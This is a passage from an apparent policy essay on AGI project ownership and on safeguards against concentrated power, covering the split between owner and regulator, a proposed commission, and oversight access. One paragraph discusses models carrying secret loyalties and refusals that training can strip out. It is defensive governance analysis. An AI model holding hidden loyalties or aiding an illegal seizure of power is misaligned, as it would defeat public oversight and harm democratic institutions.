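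*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, which the research group Forethought published in late 2024, concluded that merging Western countries' efforts would probably be a mistake, largely because it would concentrate power. Forethought also produced the coup paper and the Intelsat paper, and Hadshar worked on all three. Their positions are compatible, since a project owned by several governments is safer than one owned by a single government, and both may be worse than having several projects.

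One safeguard that could reduce the danger is to keep the owner and the regulator apart. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974 because they conflicted. A law on AI stakes could likewise give the shares to a fund that had no contact with the officials who test models or issue export orders. This would be fairly easy for a passive stake but much harder for a controlling one, because the government's directors would have to discuss safety tests at every board meeting.

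As further protections, members of Sanders's commission would serve for five years, publish their votes every quarter, and be barred from working for an AI company for five years afterwards. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, but this restriction would protect them only as far as the courts were willing to enforce it. The commission would also sit inside the Treasury, whose secretary the president can dismiss at will. No more than four commissioners could come from one party, but four would still be a majority.

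Davidson and colleagues suggest building some limits into the models themselves. Developers could train an AI to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and outside experts could search each new version for secret loyalties. But whoever controls training can remove such a refusal, so the experts would need to see how the laboratory made the model and confirm that the government was using the version they had checked. A joint project could also require two or more member states to approve any change to the model's rules.

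They also want more than one branch of government to have powerful AI. If the Defense Department could use a model to search millions of documents in an afternoon, a congressional committee investigating the department with a staff of twenty would need the same model, with access that the department could not cut off.
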